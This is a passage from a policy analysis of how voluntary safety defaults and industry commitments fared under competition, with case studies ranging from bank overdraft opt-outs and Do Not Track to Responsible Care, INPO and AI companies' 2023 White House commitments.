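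That figure can't be converted into one for companies, because nobody knows whether a company's threshold grows with its revenue, its profits or the time its managers have. The direction of the effect probably applies to companies too. Berger and colleagues suggest that high prices lead people to think more slowly and analytically, and a large company is supposed to treat any large cost that way.

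The airline's website also displayed the price as customers moved the slider, whereas the Swiss electricity supplier mentioned its cheaper product in a postscript. A developer's managers are more like the airline's customers because they can estimate what a delayed launch will cost. They should therefore be more sensitive to the price of a default than the Swiss firms were.

### Banks against a protective default

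Companies may also try to get other people to leave a default. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) examined a rule that American regulators introduced in 2010 and explicitly modelled on automatic pension enrolment. The rule stopped banks from charging a fee when a cash withdrawal or one-off debit card payment overdrew an account, unless the customer had agreed to the bank's overdraft service. If customers did nothing, the bank would normally decline the transaction without charging a fee.

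Banks had a lot to lose. By one estimate, these fees brought in $20 billion in 2009. In a 2006 study, the median fee was $27, while the median debit card overdraft was about $20. If the customer repaid the money after a week, the fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%.

Regulators tried to protect the default. A bank had to describe the service in a separate notice, get the customer's active agreement, and offer the same account terms to people who declined. Many customers still left the default:

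| Customers | Share who agreed to overdraft fees |
|---|---|
| One large bank, November 2010: ten or more overdrafts a year | 53% |
| Same bank: four to nine overdrafts a year | 41% |
| Same bank: fewer than four overdrafts a year | 21% |
| Group of large banks, end of 2010: all accounts | 15% |
| Some large banks, 2012: new accounts | Over 50% |
| Community banks offering the service: all accounts | 60% |

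Across the large banks, 85% of accounts were still at the default by the end of 2010, so the default had some effect. But most customers never overdrew and had no reason to change it. Before the rule, the 14% of customers who overdrew five or more times a year had incurred over 90% of the fees. These frequent overdrafters were the people regulators most wanted to protect and the most likely to leave the default. By one estimate, banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, though that total includes fees on cheques, which the rule didn't cover.

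Banks made it easy for customers to leave the default and tiresome to keep it. They sent stamped reply cards, let customers agree to leave by pressing a button on a cash machine, and phoned frequent overdrafters at home. New customers had to tick a box either way, so inertia no longer favoured the default. Online customers often couldn't reach their accounts until they had answered. In one survey, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. In another, 60% said they wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, although no such fee existed.

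Many of these customers may not have wanted the service. More than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. Over half of those who had paid a fee on a card payment or cash withdrawal didn't believe they had ever agreed to the service.

Willis identified four conditions that make a default likely to fail:

1. A company opposes the default strongly enough to spend money on moving people out of it.
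2. The company can reach them while they are making the choice.
3. They find the choice confusing.
4. They have no clear preference.

Confusion and weak preferences can also make people stay with a default, because they don't know what else to do. These conditions seem to help whoever controls how the choice is presented. Both are also present in automatic pension enrolment, but employers and pension providers generally gain when workers save, so nobody works to undo the default.

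In *Nudges That Fail* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudges, gave two main reasons why defaults fail. Either people already have strong preferences, or someone uses a successful "counternudge" to push them the other way.

Companies had less to gain from undermining a similar default for credit cards. Under a 2009 law, card issuers also needed a customer's consent before they could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit. But other rules effectively capped the fee at $35 a month, and most issuers decided that persuading customers to agree wasn't worth the cost. In the threshold model, the cap reduced G. This is evidence for combining a default with a binding rule that makes undermining the default less profitable.

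Even very large organisations leave a default when the people who control the choice stand to gain. In almost every US state, shareholders can by default claim damages from directors who do their work carelessly, but a company's charter can waive that right. Willis cites a count in which 99 of the 100 largest companies had adopted such a waiver. The directors who benefit from the waiver also draft the charter amendments.

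An AI company that rents out models could be in a similar position to the banks. Suppose a law required it to sell its model with the safety filter on, and customers used the model less because the filter blocked some requests. The company would have a reason to offer a one-click way to turn the filter off, and to remind customers of it at every login. Business customers might be harder to confuse than people with overdrafts, but many small ones have no specialist who could judge the filter.

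### Leaving without finding out

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that people are often no more likely to stay with a default when it is hard to know whether leaving is wise. They separate the effort of leaving, such as filling in a form, from the effort of learning enough to decide well. People who leave can't avoid the form, but they can skip the learning and leave on a hunch, which they call uninformed opt-out.

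Their main example is retirement saving. Changing a savings rate takes one tick on a form, but choosing the right rate requires estimating one's lifetime income and future needs. About 60% of employees switched away from the default when it was to save nothing, and a similar share did so when it was to save 3% of pay. Most had only a vague sense that the default rate was wrong for them, and few had anything like the information they needed to decide.

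This means that F in the threshold model is often smaller than it looks. For example, the bank that loses $40,000 of business a year to its filter can turn it off with a $2,000 form. If it had to study the risks properly first, at a cost of $50,000, the total of $52,000 would keep the filter on for the first year. But it can skip the study, guess that the risk is small, and turn the filter off for $2,000.

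The bank's guess may well be biased towards abandoning the default. The bank hears from customers whenever the filter blocks a harmless question, but it may never learn of the attacks the filter prevents. A bank that has read alarming news about chatbots could make the opposite mistake and keep a useless filter.

A regulator or cloud company could require the study before anyone turns the filter off. The bank would then have to pay $52,000 to turn it off, and would know more when it decided. If it found the filter useless, it could still turn it off, which would be better than keeping it out of ignorance. The requirement would help only if somebody checked that the study was serious.

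### A race between two developers

In the threshold model, the advantage over rivals is a fixed sum, but it may depend on what the rivals do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize, such as control of a new market. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Working safely costs money and moves the developer forward at speed 1. Working unsafely saves that money and moves the developer forward at a higher speed, s. But an unsafe winner has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

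Suppose that s is 1.5, p is 50%, and a safe developer that wins alone earns $100 million for each round the race lasts. An unsafe developer finishes in two-thirds of the time, so if it wins alone and avoids disaster, it earns $150 million a round. Developers that tie share the prize. If the prize is so large that the smaller costs and income along the way hardly matter, a developer can expect to earn, per round:

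| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | $50 million | $0 |
| Developer works unsafely | $75 million | $37.5 million |

Each developer does better by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, though both would earn more if both worked safely than if neither did. Two developers deciding whether to delay a launch face the same problem. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, so unsafe work spreads in their model.

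The result depends on the risk of disaster. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if

p > 1 − 1/s

but safe work spreads by itself only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, unsafe work is so dangerous to the developer itself that safe work spreads without any rule. Between the thresholds, both developers would be better off working safely, but competition leads them to work unsafely. Below 33%, they earn more by taking the risk.

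Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that keeps its promise can punish one that cheats by slowing it down, but doing so also slows the punisher. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no punishment, but a rival willing to commit may respond by working unsafely too.

Such agreements made safe work more common in the range where competition would otherwise prevent it, but their effect depended on the punishment. In one version, punishing a cheat cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, and developers that kept their promises and punished cheats did well. In another, punishing a cheat brought the punisher to a halt, and some cheats survived. An outside institution that punished cheats had a similar effect, though a weaker one when its penalty was smaller.

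A promise with no penalty for breaking it changes none of the figures in the table. A developer that broke its promise would still earn $75 million against a rival that kept to the agreement. Han and colleagues call their commitments voluntary because companies can choose whether to join, but those that join and break the commitment are penalized. The Joint Commitment in Washington has no such penalty, so the model provides little support for it unless a damaged reputation would slow a company down as much as the penalty does.

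On these figures, a company might obey a rule only if it expects its rivals to obey. A developer gains $25 million a round by abandoning safe work while its rival stays safe, but $37.5 million if the rival has already abandoned it. Suppose any developer that abandoned safe work were certain to face a legal penalty of $30 million a round. Two developers would both work safely if each expected the other to obey, but both would break the law and pay the penalty if each expected the other to break it. A penalty of $40 million would exceed both gains, so both developers would work safely whatever they expected of each other.

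Han and colleagues prefer these agreements to punishing all unsafe work, because blanket punishment would also stop developers from taking risks that pay off. But they count only what developers earn, so a disaster in their model hurts only the developer. When s is 1.5, unsafe work counts as desirable in the model even with a 30% chance of disaster. That might be acceptable for a product that could bankrupt its maker, but not for one that could help someone start a pandemic. Their objection to blanket punishment therefore doesn't apply to the catastrophic risks that the new state laws cover.

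The model may also exaggerate the pressure to race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and leaving out the social setting in which companies work. Laboratories can share safety tests, or agree in advance to share very large profits. Several AI developers already sell competing products, so a company that comes second may lose much less than in the model.

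### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, each acting as a company racing against one other company. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize.

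Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For someone who always chose the unsafe option, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks also didn't predict what they did. The best predictor was the rival's last move. In otherwise similar positions, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker.

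If companies behave like the players, the threshold model is too simple. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no clear effect on how common unsafe work was, although the model implies that a larger expected loss should always reduce it. The players also seemed to react to what their rival had just done, whereas the model assumes that a company can calculate the gain from leaving a default in advance. A frontier developer might therefore keep an expensive safety test for years and drop it soon after a competitor does, even if the test costs no more than before.

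The participants were individuals playing a short game. The link between a player's choice and the rival's last move came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, and it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's. Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

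## What happened to voluntary schemes outside AI when competition grew

Players in an online race risk only a small payment, while companies in other industries have had far more to gain by abandoning voluntary safety and privacy schemes. Several of those schemes are well documented. For each one, it helps to know what the scheme made easy, what a company gained by leaving it or staying in name only, who could see it doing so, and whether a binding rule later changed anything.

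The six cases here are well known, not a random sample. Researchers and journalists prefer to write about schemes that failed badly or succeeded famously, so four disappointments and two successes are weak evidence of a new scheme's odds. Competition also didn't grow in every case. In some, the promise became more expensive to keep, and in others, rivals had put pressure on one another from the start.

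### Do Not Track

Advertising companies track people across websites to decide which adverts to show them. Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could send to every site to request that its user not be tracked. Microsoft and Apple added the signal to their browsers in spring 2011. That September the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group to define what honouring it meant. No American law required anyone to honour it, but in February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations with more than 5,000 member companies, promised at a White House event to respect the signal when users had chosen it.

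The signal made it easy for users to refuse tracking, but it didn't reduce what each refusal cost advertising companies, because advertisers pay more to reach people whose interests they know. Suppose an advertising company earns $100 million a year and loses half its income from each person it can't track. Honouring the signal costs it $2.5 million a year if 5% of people send it, and $20 million if a popular browser sends it automatically and the share rises to 40%. Rivals that ignore the signal keep their income.

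In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings*, issued that October, told members that they didn't have to honour a signal set by a browser maker, and that the bodies policing the alliance's rules would not penalise them for ignoring it. The alliance argued that such a signal "represents browser-manufacturer choice" and not the user's. It had a point, since a user who never opened the settings hasn't expressed a view, but that also means the user hasn't agreed to tracking.

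The W3C's group had the same argument. Mike Zaneis, who represented advertisers, reminded the privacy campaigner Jeffrey Chester that Chester had once agreed that sites need not respect signals switched on by default. Chester replied that the alliance's "intransigent position" would be to blame if no meaningful standard emerged.

Yahoo said in October 2012 that it would ignore Internet Explorer 10's Do Not Track signal, and in 2014 it stopped honouring the signal from any browser. Microsoft stopped turning it on by default in 2015. The W3C closed its Tracking Protection Working Group on 17 January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the system and there was no sign that more planned to, according to the group's final note, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*. Apple removed the signal from Safari a month later. By then the signal could harm privacy, because an unusual browser setting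 helps trackers recognise a particular user (University of Oxford, 2020).

Unlike the banks Willis described, which had to persuade customers to leave the overdraft default, advertisers didn't have to persuade anybody. Microsoft had preset the consumer's choice, but an advertising company that did nothing still tracked people, so the default for companies had never changed. The W3C had designed a reply that a site could send to confirm whether it was tracking, but sending it was voluntary too, so users couldn't see who was ignoring the setting.

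### The same signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically much like Do Not Track and tells each site not to sell or share the user's personal data. The difference is legal. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a growing number of US states give people a right to refuse such sales, and the signal is a way to exercise it. California's regulations require businesses to honour it. The state's attorney general fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring it, and Disney later paid $2.75 million under the same privacy law, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

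In February 2021 fewer than ten websites had adopted the signal. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, later tested 11,708 sites by visiting them automatically and checking what each did with a visitor's privacy settings. In April 2024 about 45% respected the refusal, according to Reflectiz's *Over Half of Websites Don't Respect User Privacy*. The first figure counts sites that had adopted the signal, while the second measures what sites did. Even so, a change this large is hard to explain without the law, because the industry had rejected nearly the same request when it was voluntary.

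But more than half of sites ignore this legal duty, so it is only a partial success. Rijo reported that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases in a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites. The auditor, webXray, described the results as "industrial-scale noncompliance", according to PYMNTS. webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it has an interest in finding them. Hausladen and colleagues concluded that enforcement matters, particularly against big publishers.

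California has responded by making violations easier to see. Since January 2026, sites have had to confirm to visitors that they honoured the signal. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, found many of these confirmations so confusing that the confusion might be deliberate. The state is also making the signal easier to send. A law described in The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) will require browsers to offer it as a setting from 2027, though users will still have to switch it on. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy regulator, invited comments on new rules for such signals.

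### Web encryption

Browser makers had much more success with encryption, which stops outsiders from reading or altering what passes between a website and its visitors. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a small file that lets browsers check that they have reached the right site. Certificates used to cost money, and someone had to install and renew each one by hand.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service whose founders included people from Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues the certificates websites need for encryption, free of charge, and software can obtain and renew them automatically. This let companies that host websites turn on encryption for all their customers. WordPress.com did so in April 2016, and site owners there didn't have to do anything to get it.

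Browsers and search engines pressed websites to encrypt at about the same time. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014. From January 2017 its Chrome browser labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 it labelled all unencrypted pages that way.

Data from the Firefox browser give a rough idea of how much convenience and Chrome's warnings each contributed. About 40% of the pages people loaded were encrypted when Let's Encrypt opened, and about half were in January 2017, when the warnings started. Let's Encrypt reported that the share had reached 81% by February 2020. The share therefore rose by about ten percentage points a year both before and after the warnings began, which suggests that convenience alone contributed a lot. However, Google had announced the warnings months beforehand, so some sites may have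 switched early to avoid them. The sites that found encryption easy probably also switched first, and growth might then have slowed without the warnings.

Once certificates were free, a site gained almost nothing by dropping encryption. A shop that encrypted its pages didn't lose customers to one that didn't, whereas an advertising company that stopped tracking people lost income to its rivals. A browser can also detect immediately whether a page is encrypted and warn the visitor, but it can't detect what an advertiser does with data on the advertiser's own computers. No general law required encryption, although the US government ordered its own agencies to use it in 2015.

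### Responsible Care

American chemical companies founded their voluntary programme, Responsible Care, because the public blamed all of them for the failures of a few. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and required all of its roughly 180 member companies to join.

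The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices for matters such as pollution and worker safety. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, but each company chose how much and how fast. Once a year, each company assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. The report did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

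King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports that federal law required from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. Since a pound of arsenic does more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they weighted each chemical by its "reportable quantity", the size of spill that triggers an emergency response:

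plant's emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity in pounds)

The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and its part of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster, while members kept to about their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn public attention towards companies outside it. Membership could also work as a "smoke screen", because outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when all followed the same code.

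In a stricter test, King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it hadn't helped.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve the selection problem that also affects the figures for OSHA's voluntary programme. If the companies with the hardest pollution problems join to get help, members will look bad even if the programme works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, Dow Chemical might join because of political pressure on a plant in New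 Jersey, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme.

Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants of non-members. That would cancel about four years of the overall decline in pollution, which was about 4% a year across all the plants. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. Neither draft found that members cut pollution more than non-members on average.

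The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The results probably differ from those for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from extra emissions falls on other people. An AI developer might likewise work hard to prevent failures that would embarrass it and do less about risks that fall mainly on the public.

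Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the program began. Members benefit from this whether or not they pollute less, which could weaken their reason to improve.

To fix the lack of checks, the association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results don't prove that certification did nothing, but they are discouraging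 for the Joint Commitment, which also relies on outside auditors who aren't backed by penalties. An auditor can certify that a company has a system for managing pollution even if the system does little to reduce it.

The chemical industry still presents Responsible Care as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members had cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2%. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell how much of either change the programme caused.

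### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had a worse version of the chemical companies' problem, because another serious accident could have led the public or the government to close every plant. INPO's inspectors regularly visit and grade each plant. The institute shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at private meetings, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. It also spreads lessons from mistakes and helps train staff, which makes safe operation cheaper for each company.

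The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the main study of INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox listed several differences from Responsible Care, including that INPO had fewer members and that government regulation limited economic competition between them. Most operators were local monopolies that could recover the cost of safety work through regulated electricity prices, so spending less on safety didn't win them customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also inspect or close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

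Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest how much INPO depended on that threat. According to Rees, the plant's managers ignored INPO's criticism for years. Then in 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Plants also face pressure from the industry's mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

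INPO's advice and training were probably useful in themselves, but nobody has been able to separate their effect from that of the NRC, which tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The whole industry joined at once, so there are no similar plants outside the scheme to compare members with.

The nuclear industry later went through something close to a test of growing competition. Around 2000, many states opened their electricity markets, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors before and after their sale with reactors that weren't sold. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved. An owner in a competitive market loses a lot of money when a reactor shuts down, which gives it a reason to prevent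 faults. INPO, the NRC and the insurer also stayed in place. The study is therefore good evidence that a scheme with strong backing can survive competition, but it can't show what would have happened with INPO alone.

### Salt in English food

England's salt programme is unusual because one voluntary scheme replaced another, and the main change was in how closely companies were monitored. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, which was independent of ministers, pressed companies to put less salt in their products. In 2006 it published targets for 85 types of food, to be met by 2010, and it later published tighter ones. Companies did not have to comply, but the agency tracked the salt content of products and used urine samples to measure how much salt people were eating. Between 2004 and 2011 salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and by 25% in sweet biscuits, according to *Food Reformulation,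 Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*.

The common targets made it easier for companies to act together. A baker that cuts salt when its rivals don't may lose customers who prefer saltier bread. If every baker cuts it a little each year, customers get used to the change and have no saltier loaf to switch to. *Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015) says the industry had reported no loss of sales from these gradual cuts.

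In 2011 the government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which gave companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. According to MacGregor and colleagues, companies could now report their progress in their own way, which made it harder to check. Some missed the 2012 targets without consequences, and the health department delayed setting new ones. Most of the charities and other outside organisations that had joined the Deal left. When the department published targets for 2017, Unilever, McDonald's and Kellogg's didn't publicly commit to them. MacGregor chaired the main campaign group for salt reduction, so this is a critic's account.

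Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, estimated how much difference the change made:

| | Yearly fall in salt eaten per day, 2003–2010 | Yearly fall after the Deal began in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g | 0.11 g |
| Women | 0.12 g | 0.07 g |

After seven years at the slower rate, the average man would be eating about 0.6 grams more salt a day than if the old trend had continued, and the average woman about 0.35 grams more. Laverty and colleagues simulated the effect of this extra salt on the English population. They attributed about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018 to the Deal.

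These estimates assume that salt intake would have kept falling at its old rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, the physiologist Alun Hughes called that assumption plausible but impossible to verify. Companies may have made the easiest cuts first, in which case progress would have slowed under any scheme. The nutritionist Tom Sanders, who has consulted for food companies, thought the estimated health effects were too large for such a small change in diet. Tan, in *Latest survey reveals that our salt intake has not come down*, reported that a survey published in 2020 found no decline in England's intake for ten years, so the stall may have started before the Deal did.

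There is good evidence for the slowdown, but not for how much of it the Deal caused. England did not introduce binding salt limits afterward, and by the end of 2017 its last targets had expired without replacement. Belgium, Portugal, Greece and several other countries set legal limits for salt in bread, according to NutraIngredients' *Failure of industry-led salt reduction policy led to increased CVD deaths* (2019). MacGregor and colleagues reported that British food companies wanted a "level playing field", and that in South Africa some of the same multinationals had preferred regulation to voluntary targets. Amodei makes the same argument for AI laws.

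### Supervision that banks could leave

In 2004, no US law gave any agency the power to supervise a large investment bank as a whole, rather than just its separate parts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore created a voluntary programme, called Consolidated Supervised Entities, to supervise the banks that joined. Five did, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, and they were free to leave.

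The banks joined the SEC's programme partly to avoid a binding rule elsewhere. The EU was about to impose its own supervision on foreign banks that lacked an equivalent at home, and joining let their European operations avoid it, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*. The programme also let the banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses, and a bank that holds less of it can make larger profits while prices are rising.

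Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan Chase. In September, Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, which put them under compulsory Federal Reserve supervision. On 26 September 2008 the SEC ended its voluntary supervision programme, which by then had no banks to supervise. SEC chairman Christopher Cox said in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the programme had been flawed from the beginning because the banks could withdraw, which weakened the SEC's authority over them.

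The SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published two critical reports that day. The report on Bear Stearns found that SEC staff had known about several warning signs, including the bank's high leverage and heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made it reduce these risks. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of its owners' money, so a fall of about 3% in the value of those assets could wipe out the bank. The SEC had also let the banks' internal auditors do work that its rules assigned to outside auditors. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* summed up the main criticism as poor oversight.

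Cox attributed these failings to the SEC's lack of legal power. That may be partly right, since an official who knows that a bank can leave has a reason not to push it hard. But Cox was defending the agency he ran, and the report also described mistakes that had little to do with the law. Bear Stearns took its risks while it was in the programme and met the capital requirements until it collapsed, so the requirements were too weak.

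Washington Mutual, a savings bank under compulsory federal supervision, also failed, the day before Cox's statement. The voluntary scheme's failure is therefore stronger evidence against weak standards and timid supervisors than against voluntary schemes in general. For AI, it suggests that officials who test models before release may be lenient with a company that is free to stop cooperating.

### Beyond the six cases

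Broader reviews of voluntary programmes are more reliable than a handful of famous examples, but most of them cover environmental schemes. In 2003 the OECD reviewed voluntary environmental policies and found that most had met their targets, but only a few had achieved clearly more than would have happened anyway. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) pooled earlier studies and found that participants hadn't improved more than non-participants.

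Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that some economists found that voluntary programmes cut pollution substantially, while others found that they had no effect or increased it. Part of the disagreement comes from the selection problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve.

Anna Bryden and colleagues (2013) reviewed agreements between governments and businesses for an evaluation of the Responsibility Deal. They concluded that such agreements can work, particularly if businesses face substantial disincentives for staying out and sanctions for breaking an agreement. Andrew King, who had studied Responsible Care with Michael Lenox, gave similar advice in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He said effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and have an impartial way to judge compliance.

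In a systematic review of salt policies, *Population level interventions in government jurisdictions for dietary sodium reduction*, Barberio (2017) found ten national or regional initiatives with enough data to measure a change. Salt intake fell in five of them, including Britain's. The review compared government initiatives with one another, so it can't show whether voluntary targets work as well as legal limits.

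INPO fits King's description well, but web encryption fits less well because much of its growth seems to have come from convenience. However, encryption cost sites almost nothing after 2015, whereas companies had to give up income or spend money to follow any of the schemes that disappointed.

| Scheme | What it made easy | Gain from leaving or shirking | Who could see | What happened | Binding rule |
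|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | Refusing tracking, for users | Advertising income | Almost nobody | Industry ignored the default signal | Its successor has legal force in California, with patchy compliance |
| Web encryption | Getting and renewing certificates | Almost nothing | Every browser | Rose from about 40% to 81% of page loads | None for most sites |
| Responsible Care | Sharing good practice | Cost of cutting pollution | Regulators and researchers, through emissions reports | No faster cuts in pollution, but fewer accidents | Existing pollution laws |
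| INPO | Training and sharing lessons | Little, under regulated prices | INPO, other operators and the NRC | Safety improved | The NRC's rules, throughout |
| Responsibility Deal | Setting and reporting one's own targets | Cost and risk of changing recipes | Less visible than before 2011 | Salt reduction slowed | None in England |
| Investment-bank supervision | Avoiding EU supervision | Higher profits from greater risk | The SEC | Programme ended after the banks failed, merged or converted | Federal Reserve supervision of the two survivors |

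## How AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

AI developers have made safety promises to governments since 2023, and outsiders have had time to check whether some of them were kept. In July of that year, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. As with the Joint Commitment of 2026, a company that broke a commitment faced no penalty for the breach itself.

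### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

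The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before evidence collection ended.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92%. Half of the companies made no image or audio models, so they met much of this commitment without doing anything. But the other half averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of them scored zero.

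These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it scored the same as one that did nothing. Some secrecy about security is sensible, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The 17% score is therefore good evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promise to protect weights, but weak evidence that companies broke it. A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

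The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Six of the first seven were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, similar to the weaker companies in the second group. This is weak evidence that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early, because Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

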